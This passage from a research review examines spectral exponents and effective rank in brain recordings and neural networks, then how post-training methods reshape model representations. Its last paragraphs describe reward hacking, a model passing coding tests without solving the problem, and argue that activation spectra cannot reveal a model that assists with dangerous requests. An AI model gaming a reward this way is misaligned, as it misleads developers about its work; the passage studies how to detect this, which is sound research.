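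An R² of 0.6 is a lenient standard, since a log-normal sample can reach 0.96. If some areas fail even this standard, there is no single exponent that a brain-like network should match. Effective rank was available for every area and rose along the visual hierarchy, with a correlation of 0.69. It therefore measured a difference between areas that s could not, although noisier responses in the higher areas might also flatten their estimated spectra.

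Ghosh and colleagues then looked for a similar change in an image network in their 2025 study. After self-supervised training, the network's spectrum followed a power law closely. Fine-tuning it to recognise particular classes raised accuracy by at least 5% on one set of images and 20% on another, but made the power-law fit worse. They conclude that the shape of the spectrum depends on what a system has to do. Anyone choosing between the versions by power-law fit would have picked the less accurate ones.

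Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed the exponent directly by training ResNet-50 image networks without labels and adding a penalty proportional to the distance between s and a chosen target. They fitted s using components 5 to 15 of one layer. They then compared that layer with recordings from 168 sites in the macaque inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects, made while the animals were shown 3,200 images.

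They measured prediction in both directions. Forward predictivity is the share of the variation in the neural responses that a regression on the network's activations explains. Reverse predictivity is the share of the variation in the network's activations that the neural responses explain. Their combined index is the harmonic mean,

2FR/(F + R),

which is low if either direction is poor.

Networks with higher exponents were easier to predict from the brain. Reverse predictivity rose from 12% without the penalty to 29% in the group with the highest exponents, between 1.2 and 1.6. The combined index rose from about 20% to 31%. These numbers imply that forward predictivity fell from roughly 60% to about 33%. Because of rounding, the 60% could be as low as 45%, but the loss is probably still larger than the "modest" one Kostousov and colleagues describe.

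The index kept improving beyond an exponent of 1, so copying the value from the mouse cortex would not have given the best match. The penalty also had effects besides changing s. Networks that it kept near the original exponent had worse reverse predictivity than the network without a penalty, and forward predictivity depended more on the strength of the penalty than on s.

Effective dimensionality, which Kostousov and colleagues measured with the participation ratio, fell as s rose, and this drop may explain much of the gain. If a network's units vary along a few shared directions, a regression from 168 recording sites has fewer patterns to reproduce. If they all varied along a single direction, predicting one unit would be enough to predict them all, even though the network would have lost most of its information about the images. An experiment that lowered the participation ratio while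 holding s fixed could separate the two explanations.

### Post-training and intended behaviour

Li and colleagues come closer to studying alignment, in the sense of models doing what people want, because they also followed models through post-training. In this stage, developers turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. The study covered three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, direct preference optimisation trains it to favour the answers that people preferred, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

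The first two methods spread the representations over more directions. They improved performance on data like the training examples but made the models less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning concentrated the representations in fewer directions, which raised the reward but made the models' answers less varied.

Preference optimisation expands a model's representations and reinforcement learning contracts them, so these two alignment methods move the spectrum in opposite directions. Both can make a model more useful, so neither a higher nor a lower exponent by itself means "better aligned". The changes also appear in effective rank, so developers could monitor them without fitting an exponent.

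A model can earn a high reward without behaving as the developer intended, for example by passing a coding test without solving the problem. To test whether an exponent detects this, researchers would need equally capable models that behave differently. They could train one copy of a model on sound tests and another on tests it can cheat, then check whether the exponent s tells the two apart in new pairs better than effective rank does.

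Even a successful test would have to rely on side effects of training, because a covariance matrix doesn't record which input produced which activation. For example, one model might help with harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones, while a second does the reverse. If the second model's activations on each dangerous request exactly matched the first's on a harmless one, and vice versa, the two models would have identical activation spectra over an equal mix of both kinds of request. Their exponents and effective ranks would therefore be the same, although only the first model behaves as intended.
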